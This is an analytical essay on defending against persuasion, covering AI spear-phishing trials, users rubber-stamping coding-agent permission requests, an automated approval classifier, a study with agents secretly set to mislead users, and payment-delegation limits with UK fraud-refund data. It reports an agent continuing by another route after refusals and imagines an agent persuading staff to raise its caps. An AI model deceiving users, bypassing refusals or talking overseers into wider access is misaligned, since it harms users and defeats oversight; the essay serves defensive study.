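The gap had closed by the team's next trial. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with 101 volunteers that they first reported in 2024. An AI tool searched the web for information about each volunteer and wrote them a personal email. These emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails from human experts, while ordinary phishing emails got 12%. When a person corrected the AI's work, the rate rose only to 56%.

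The equal scores are more informative than the high rates, because the volunteers were easy targets. They had agreed to receive marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied. Each group also had only about 25 people, and the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date.

A much larger trial took place at TU Braunschweig, a German university, which told its 7,741 employees a week beforehand to expect a phishing exercise. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system only the employees' email addresses and let it search the web for other information about them.

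| Type of email | Emails delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Same text for everyone, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Same text for everyone, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Personalised emails from the AI were nearly three times as likely to get a click as generic ones. Part of that difference may come from who received them, because employees with no public information about them could only be sent generic emails. Among employees with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, so personalisation probably accounts for somewhat less than the full difference in the table.

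The human expert did better than the AI but spent seven minutes on each email. At that rate, the expert would have needed about 390 hours to write the 3,310 emails that the AI sent. The AI's emails cost about three cents each. Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately, so an attacker with access to a stronger model could probably do better.

Trials like this are hard to repeat with the newest models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate AI-written emails instead of sending them to the people described in them, because a direct test would have raised serious ethical concerns. Ratings show how suspicious an email looks to someone paying attention to it, but a busy employee may read it less carefully.

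BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of the Braunschweig team work, recommends adding personal emails to staff training. It also recommends containing attacks more strictly, on the assumption that some accounts will be compromised.

### Warnings that people heed and warnings they ignore

In the trial by Lain and colleagues, warnings worked far better than training. A third of the employees received the fake emails with no warning, a third with a short notice that the email looked suspicious, and a third with a notice that also listed the reasons.

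| Notice above the email | Clicks | Approximate click rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% |

Either notice prevented about two thirds of the clicks, and the reasons added little. But the company knew which emails were fake, so it could put a notice on every one. A real filter misses some attacks and flags some legitimate messages.

Studies of web browsers show how much false alarms affect whether people heed warnings. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published an analysis of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People ignored about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's, but they ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate. Many of the certificate problems were harmless mistakes by the site's owner, so people had often been right to carry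 on.

Permission lists on early Android phones worked even less well. Before installing an application, users saw a list of everything it could use. Felt and other colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of the people they studied paid attention to the list. In a survey of 308 users, 3% correctly answered three questions about what the permissions meant. The list appeared with every application, harmless or not, and by then people had usually decided they wanted the application.

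Psychologists call it *habituation* when people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. This helps explain why a rare, usually accurate warning can work well while a routine one has little effect.

### Approving what a coding agent wants to do

A *coding agent*, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, asks the developer for approval before running a command that might do damage. This permission request is the closest thing in wide use today to the bookkeeper's "share" button.

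Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run commands. That doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

The same article describes an experiment that tested attention more directly. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. During each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

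Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so they might have been more careful at work. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, and low stakes alone would not explain it.

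Developers who are careful elsewhere behave much the same way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. People who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but knowing the risk evidently wasn't enough to make them check.

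Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had told the agent to stop asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For instance, an agent might ask a developer to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

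People are much more critical when they understand the question. Claude Code sometimes presents users with a plan, and Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many users who rejected a plan probably wanted a better one and had not spotted a danger. But the difference suggests that a firm should ask its bookkeeper to approve a whole task, described in plain language, rather than each of its fifty steps.

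Restricting an agent in advance reduces how often it asks for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that confining Claude Code to a *sandbox*, an area where it can act freely but which it cannot leave without permission, cut permission requests by 84%. Besides containing damage, least authority lets people give each request more attention, because an agent that can do less harm needs to ask less often. The remaining requests are to reach outside the sandbox, and these are also the ones an attacker would want approved.

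A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an AI agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. In a capability-secure system, the agent would have no other route to the resource, though it could ask again or ask someone else.

Anthropic's automated check is also relevant to the idea of an AI adviser that never passes on a persuader's words. The check reads the user's instructions and the agent's proposed commands, but none of the agent's explanations. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removed them "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". When the developers let the check read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands, it became worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.

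Even so, it let through 17% of a set of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work. In most of the failures that the developers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might have asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) without intending it to overwrite the project's history. The article advises against relying on the check instead of careful human review where a mistake would do serious harm.

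### When the agent misleads its user

A developer who approves a dangerous command has at least been shown the command. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent they are working with gives them false or harmful results. The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or booking a trip. Every task came with an AI agent that the researchers had secretly set up to work against the user.

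The study's two headline figures, 8.6% and 2.7%, both describe people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether anything about the agent's work had seemed unusual, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% also described correctly what had gone wrong. The larger figure therefore includes people with only a vague doubt, who might have gone ahead anyway.

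Stronger warnings helped, but most people still reported nothing unusual. With a reminder beside every reply, 20.0% noticed something. With an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious, 25.0% did, and 17.2% could describe the problem. These comparisons are rough because the paper gives two different sets of sizes for the three groups.

The alert was most useful when people could check the agent's work easily:

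| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering emails | 9.3% | 15% |

Reading through a letter takes a minute, but checking a travel recommendation means looking up every alternative. An alert on the bookkeeper's screen would probably help more if it also showed the ledger entry and the supplier's known phone number.

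Warnings could also backfire. People who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the deception often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that somebody was looking after them, as employees may have done with the training page in the study by Lain and colleagues. Adding warnings that aren't easy to act on could leave a firm's staff less careful than before.

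Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but those who were more confident noticed no more than the others. Technical experts did slightly worse than everyone else (6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer), but such a small difference is weak evidence about experts.

The study probably overstates how gullible people would be with their own money. Participants earned a fee for completing tasks in which nothing of theirs was at risk, and the instructions encouraged them to concentrate on the task. They also failed to notice bad work, which is different from agreeing to hand over authority. But the agents followed a fixed plan, whereas a more capable deceiver could adapt to each person.

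More than 90% of those who noticed a deception despite having to deal with reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future, and Li and colleagues propose using such simulations as training. But an intention to be careful is weak evidence that someone will be. In the trials at the hospital and the company, people were also taught straight after being deceived, and their later behaviour improved little or not at all.

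### Logins that leave nothing to give away

People can still make the mistake with all these methods. Passkeys prevent it because they work only at the real site's address. A *security key*, a small separate device for signing in, prevents it in the same way.

In 2018, Google told Krebs on Security that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. Google had no control group and may not know about every intrusion. Its record is still striking compared with that of a hospital where more than half of employees clicked on a phishing link within eight months.

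In 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages that led to a copy of the company's login page. Three of them, or about 4%, typed in their passwords, much the same rate as for generic emails in Braunschweig. The passwords worked, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare also required a security key. Twilio, another technology company, faced a similar attack at about the same time, and the attackers got in with logins that employees had given away.

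Google published a broader comparison in 2019, based on attacks on its customers' accounts. The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of check stopped.

| Check at login | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Customers who choose to use a security key are probably more careful than average, which may explain some of the difference. But one would expect this order, because a thief can talk someone into reading out a code or approving a prompt.

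This protection does not make logging in harder. Microsoft reported in 2025 that people who tried to sign in with a passkey succeeded about 98% of the time, compared with 32% for passwords. Employees therefore have little reason to bypass it, whereas people using coding agents have more reason to bypass permission requests.

Attackers have turned to the decisions people still have to make, such as whether to let someone who has lost a key or phone back into their account. In August 2023 Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, warned that attackers were phoning its customers' help desks and persuading staff to remove every extra login check from the accounts of users with high-level access. The cleaning-products company Clorox alleges in a lawsuit that an intruder got into its systems that month by calling a help desk run by its contractor Cognizant, where staff reset passwords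 without checking who was asking. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, and Cognizant denies responsibility.

Other attacks let the victim log in properly and then exploit the login. In February 2025, Microsoft described how attackers sent people a code, supposedly for joining a meeting, and asked them to enter it on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page. Entering the code connected the attackers' device to the victim's account. A security key does not prevent this, because the victim is on Microsoft's real site. The callers who got employees to approve a hostile program for Salesforce relied on the same weakness.

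It is hard to prove that stronger logins caused this shift, since these methods also work against companies that still use passwords. But an attacker would be left with these methods against a company that had got rid of passwords.

### Why a payment is harder to protect than a login

Across these trials, defences worked better the less they relied on people noticing something. Phishing training changed behaviour by at most a couple of percentage points. Accurate warnings prevented about two thirds of clicks, and security keys stopped nearly all attacks that depended on a fake login page. The studies measured different things in different places, so their effect sizes are not strictly comparable, but that cannot explain differences this large.

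A more persuasive attacker should widen the gap between security keys and vigilance. The emails in the phishing trials could not answer questions or try again with a better story. An AI could do both, which would presumably make vigilance less effective but would not weaken a security key.

The bookkeeper's firm would therefore like a payment account that works like a security key. A security key checks whether a site's address matches the one on record, and it can always refuse a mismatch because no honest person needs to log in to their bank at the wrong address. A payment to a new account is harder to judge, because a theft and the first payment to a new supplier can look identical to the system, and a firm that refused both could never change suppliers. Telling them apart takes knowledge about the world and about what the firm wants, and Anthropic's check shows that software also makes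 mistakes about what people want.

A machine can handle parts of the decision by looking them up. Suppose the bookkeeper makes 200 payments a month and 190 go to accounts that the firm has paid before. The system can check those account numbers against its records without asking her, which leaves her with ten decisions instead of 200. Anthropic's testers were about three times as likely to catch a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 requests. If she is at all like them, she will make those ten decisions more carefully.

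A thief would probably aim for one of those ten, or try to get a false account number into the records, just as attackers turned to help desks. Someone must still judge the exceptions, but the firm can choose who does so and how quickly. A help desk could refuse to reset a login until the employee appears in person or a manager confirms the request on a known number. That would be intolerable for every login, but it is bearable for the few people who lose a key.

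## How far limits on delegation contain a persuaded person

A firm can limit how much it loses to a bad decision about an unusual payment, even though it can't guarantee that the person deciding will judge well. Some of these limits protect the firm only if persuasion usually fails, while others would work even if it always succeeded.

### Limits a firm can set in advance

The table lists limits that the bookkeeper's firm could put on its payment account. The last column gives an obvious next move for an agent that has already persuaded her.

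| Limit | Example | What the agent could try next |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The agent can pay out at most £200 a day | Ask for a higher cap, or keep taking £200 |
| Expiry | Its access ends after three days | Ask her to renew it |
| Revocation | The owner can switch off its access at any time | Keep the owner from noticing |
| Delay | A payment to a new account waits 24 hours | Keep her convinced until tomorrow |
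| Several approvers | A colleague must approve the same payment | Persuade the colleague too |
| Power no single person can grant | Nobody can raise the cap alone | Persuade enough people to raise it together |

A grant with an expiry date ends even if everyone is still convinced that nothing is wrong, whereas revocation requires someone to notice a problem and act. To keep access past the expiry date, a persuader has to convince someone to grant it again.

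A bookkeeper who holds the whole capability can pay without the second signature that the firm's rule requires. The firm can prevent this by giving each approver only part of what a payment needs. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key so that, for example, any two of three people can rebuild it, while one part alone reveals nothing. A firm can also leave a dangerous power out of the system, as a wallet that could only make transfers would have done at Bybit.

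### Fifty attempts on two approvers

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a second approver helps. Suppose each attempt to persuade the bookkeeper succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 64%, the same as for one attempt on each of fifty employees.

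The firm now adds a colleague who is equally hard to persuade, and both must approve the same request. If their mistakes are independent, a request succeeds with probability *p*², or 0.04%. Over 50 requests, the chance of at least one success falls from 64% to 2%.

But two people in the same office may well believe the same story, because they know the same suppliers, read the same ledger and worry about the same deliveries. If half of each approver's failures come from arguments that work on both of them, the chance of success per request is about 0.5*p* + (0.5*p*)², or 1.01%. Over 50 requests it is about 40%, so most of the benefit of the second approver is lost.

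A third approver with the same shared weakness would only reduce the total from 39.8% to 39.5%. Making the existing two less alike would help more. If they shared only a tenth of their failures, the total would be about 11%. The firm could have one of them check the ledger while the other phones the supplier, or use an AI adviser as one of the approvers. Neither change would help much if both approvers relied on the agent for their facts, as Bybit's three signers relied on one altered page.

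The timing of approvals matters as well. Suppose the system stores the bookkeeper's approval until her colleague's arrives. The agent can then make 50 separate attempts on each of them. It has a 64% chance of eventually persuading each one, so its chance of persuading both is about 40% (0.64 × 0.64). That is as bad as when the approvers share a weakness, even though these two do not. The firm can prevent this by making an approval lapse if the other person refuses or does not respond within, say, an hour.

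The next table shows how these results change as the persuader improves. Each figure is the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

| Arrangement | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two independent approvers, same request | 2% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| Two approvers who share half their failures | 40% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| Two independent approvers, stored approvals | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

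Nobody has measured *p* for a request to share a payment account, and real attempts would affect one another, since a refusal might make the bookkeeper more cautious or repeated requests might wear her down. Still, the table shows why people who disagree about how persuasive AI will become also disagree about second signatures. If *p* is 2%, a good second approver adds a lot of protection, but at 50% even two independent approvers almost certainly fail if the agent can keep trying.

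### When persuasion always works

Suppose now that *p* is 1, so the bookkeeper and her colleague agree to everything. Their approvals no longer protect the firm, but a cap still does. If the agent can pay out no more than £200 a day and its access is certain to end within three days, the firm can lose at most £600, whatever the value of *p*.

The cap has to apply to any period of 24 hours, however. If the system counted by calendar day, the agent could take £200 late on Monday evening and £200 on each of the next three days before its 72 hours ran out, for a total of £800. The cap also has to cover the whole account rather than each grant, or the bookkeeper could share the account with 20 agents and lose £12,000. In a capability system, every capability to pay could send payments through one program that keeps a running total, so that passing on access would not multiply the allowance.

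The main weakness is that raising the cap is also a grant of authority. If the bookkeeper can change the cap in a settings menu, an agent that can persuade her of anything will persuade her to do that first. It can persuade her to renew its access in the same way. The £600 limit holds only if the agent cannot reach anyone who can lift it.

Giving that power to the owner may not stop the agent from getting the cap raised. Even if the agent cannot contact the owner, it can work through the bookkeeper. She believes its story, so she will sincerely argue for a higher cap, and the owner has good reason to trust her. The Philipps did something similar when they invented an urgent contract to get their bank to unfreeze their account. An owner who wants to check the story has to ask the supplier, because the bookkeeper can only repeat what the agent told her.

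A waiting period doesn't restore the £600 limit by itself either. If a higher cap takes effect only after seven days, the agent can ask for the increase first and for access to the account a week later. But the delay gives other people time to find out. If someone outside the conversation has an independent 30% chance each day of noticing that something is wrong, the chance that they notice within a week is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. This is true however well the agent persuades the bookkeeper, as long as other people are looking and have evidence that the agent cannot alter.

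The simplest hard limit is to give the agent access only to a separate account holding £600. The firm would then need to protect the authority to top up that account. It could agree with its bank that top-ups require two directors to visit a branch. This would be inconvenient, but nobody could approve a top-up from the chat window.

Limits on money also don't protect secrets. An agent with one minute of access to the firm's mailbox might copy years of correspondence before anyone could revoke that access. A cap on how much the agent can read would help, unless the most damaging message is among the first few it reads.

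A tight cap may also keep a firm from doing its work. A limit of £200 a day allows about £6,000 a month, but a firm with large suppliers might owe £200,000. Such a firm would have to exempt accounts it has paid before and cap only payments to new ones. The cap's protection would then depend on who can add accounts to the exempt list, and that authority is one more grant an agent could try to obtain.

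### The UK's rules on authorised payments

The UK has tried delays and refunds nationally. In *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own account. As Mrs Philipp found when she sued Barclays, the law used to leave such losses with the customer, although many banks refunded victims voluntarily. In October 2024 the government gave banks more time to investigate suspicious payments, and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory.

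Until then, a bank had to deliver most payments by the end of the next business day or refuse them. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that a bank may now hold a payment within the UK for up to a further 72 hours, under these conditions:

1. By the end of the next business day, the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
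2. It needs more time to question the payer or someone else who could help.
3. It tells the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what information it needs, unless the law forbids this.
4. It covers any interest or charges that the delay causes, but not, for example, the profit from a missed investment.

The Treasury hopes that the extra time will "break the spell" of the fraudster. But a bank can delay a payment only after becoming suspicious, and the Treasury does not let banks hold whole categories of payment as a precaution. A persuader who can make a payment look ordinary may therefore avoid the delay, whereas a hold on every payment to a new account would still apply. The customer may also spend the delay reassuring the bank. Mrs Philipp confirmed both of her payments by telephone. Her payments would not have qualified for the extra time, because they went abroad.

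Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, describes the refund rules, which cover individuals, charities and very small businesses tricked into making a domestic payment. Victims can recover up to £85,000 per claim, and the firms that sent and received the money each pay half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100, and can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care. The rules generally do not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or between a victim's own accounts.

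A refund moves the loss to companies that control the delays and warnings and haven't spoken to the persuader, but it doesn't stop anyone from being persuaded. One of these companies told Frontier Economics that the refund rules were "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included a system for holding risky payments. The company said its losses were about half its forecast, though a forecast is a weak baseline.

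### Did the rules reduce losses?

Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of APP fraud was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The improvement was greatest at the firms with the most to lose from the new rules. The five firms that had received the most fraudulent money relative to their size reduced that rate by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five that had received the least reduced it by more than 23%.

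This suggests that making firms pay for fraud gave them a reason to prevent it, though the worst performers also had the most room to improve. The refund rules covered all the firms at once, so there was no control group. The new power to delay payments also began in the same month, so comparing the periods before and after can't separate the effects of the two policies.

The banking industry's figures, which seem to contradict the evaluation, are compiled differently. Seers (2026) reports for Reuters that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance, the industry body behind that figure, counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, and it includes payments abroad and losses by larger companies. Frontier Economics dates a fraud by when the payment was made. To keep its comparison consistent, it also included only frauds that victims reported within six months.

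That choice is reasonable for comparing one year with another, but it leaves out many of the deceptions that lasted longest. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it. The 21% fall is therefore mainly a fall in frauds that people noticed fairly quickly. It is much weaker evidence about the manipulation that most worries critics of capability security, which victims might not notice for years.

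More recent figures are worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives UK Finance's results for the first half of 2026:

| | First half of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| APP fraud losses | £316m | Up 22% |
| APP fraud cases | 138,345 | Up 25% |
| Unauthorised fraud losses | £343.5m | Down 2% |
| Unauthorised fraud cases | 1.64 million | Down 17% |

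Late reporting probably doesn't explain the whole increase in APP fraud. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for something that typically never arrives, and most buyers presumably notice that within weeks. *Unauthorised fraud*, in which the criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission, fell over the same period. One would expect this if criminals were moving from breaking into accounts to persuading people, but two figures from one half-year aren't enough to establish that.

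Banks returned £205.7 million to APP victims in those six months, or 65% of the losses, which left about £110 million unrecovered. PSR (2026) reports a higher refund rate, 88% between October 2024 and March 2026, because it counts only the money in qualifying claims. The 65% rate is closer to what a typical victim can expect before knowing whether their claim qualifies.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that refunds have improved outcomes for victims but are not stopping fraud. UK Finance has an interest in this conclusion because it represents the companies that pay the refunds and wants social media platforms to take on more responsibility. The conclusion is still consistent with how the rules work. The £85,000 limit caps only what a victim can claim, and the refund rules do not limit how much a victim can send or prevent another payment the next day. Delays and refunds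 make intervention more likely and spread the cost, but they do not cap the total loss the way the £600 account would.

Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments the rules don't cover. According to Frontier Economics, consumers' losses on international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, partly because cryptocurrency use was growing. Limiting one payment method is less useful if a persuader can get the victim to use another, so a firm that caps bank transfers should also check what its staff can do with a company card.

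The bookkeeper's firm might get little help from these protections. The refund rules exclude all but the smallest businesses, and a larger firm can agree with its bank to opt out of the delays. It is also unclear how a bank would treat a payment made by an AI agent. The PSR wrote its rules for people who are deceived into authorising a payment, but the bookkeeper might have authorised the agent, which then made the payment itself.

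### Slower business

Every delay also holds up honest people. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) reviews the British government's estimates of what new rules will cost. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) puts the share of payments that might raise a fraud alert at 0.04% to 0.24%, or 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments. Frontier Economics counts about 40,000 fraudulent payments a month in 2023, or 480,000 a year. If the alert figures are also annual, at least four in five alerts would have concerned honest payments even if every fraudulent payment had raised one, and at the upper end of the range the share would have been at least 97%.

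Banks do not have to hold every payment that raises an alert, and a phone call may settle many of them. But a supplier waiting for a held payment may not care that the delay is a precaution. The RPC notes that delays may affect small businesses more than large ones. Writing on behalf of the electronic money industry before the rules took effect, Sabri (2024) pointed out in *EMA letter to HMT on Draft SI on delay in payments* that the draft set no objectives for monitoring the rules' impact.

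So far the damage to ordinary business seems modest. Frontier Economics finds that some payments have become harder to make, mainly risky ones such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, but use of instant bank transfers has kept growing. It estimates that the refund rules cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rules caused only two thirds of the fall, or about £49 million, the policy would roughly break even. The benefit could also be larger than estimated, because fraud might have grown without the rules and the calculation leaves out the distress that victims avoided.

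Another worry is that people who expect a refund will take less care. There is little sign of this. The PSR reports that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, though some firms told Frontier Economics that it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules, so the rules can't have made most consumers less careful.

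### Pressure to delegate more

A firm may undo its own limits because they are inconvenient. If the cap blocks honest payments every week, staff will ask the owner to raise it, and the owner may eventually let the bookkeeper raise it herself. If the second approver is often away, someone may share a password. Each step seems reasonable at the time, but together they return the power to lift the limit to people the agent might be able to persuade.

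An agent could get the cap raised sooner without lying. It might find many small invoices that need paying today and accurately report how much time the firm is losing to the cap. The owner would then have good evidence for raising it. A firm that expects this can decide in advance when to review its limits, for example once a quarter, using figures from its own records. With quarterly reviews, a badly chosen cap could stay in place for up to three months.

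### Many small grants

Criminals also adapt to limits by asking for less at a time. Frontier Economics finds some evidence that fraudsters now encourage victims to make several smaller payments instead of one large one. Open Banking (2026) describes a similar pattern in payments that people start through apps connected to their bank accounts. In early 2026, frauds of this kind were more frequent, but the average loss fell to £676. A check that applies only above £1,000 would miss a payment of that size.

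Dividing authority into small pieces doesn't automatically reduce the expected loss. Suppose the bookkeeper makes one decision about £10,000, with a 2% chance of being persuaded to approve a theft. The expected loss is £200. If the firm divides this into 50 decisions about £200 each, and the chance stays at 2% for each, the expected loss is still £200. The firm is now very unlikely to lose all the money, but it has a 64% chance of losing some.

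The limit could even increase the expected loss if the bookkeeper, like Anthropic's testers, became less careful as the requests piled up. If her chance of approving a theft rose from 2% to 6%, the expected loss would rise from £200 to £600. If she agreed to everything, the agent would get the full £10,000 with or without the limit, though it would take longer with the limit.

Small grants therefore help mainly when someone checks for misuse between them. If a colleague who never talks to the agent checks the bank statement each evening and can stop further payments, the firm might lose one day's allowance instead of £10,000. Without such a check, the firm needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment. A limit of £200 a day with no overall cap would let an agent take £73,000 in a year if the bookkeeper kept renewing its access.
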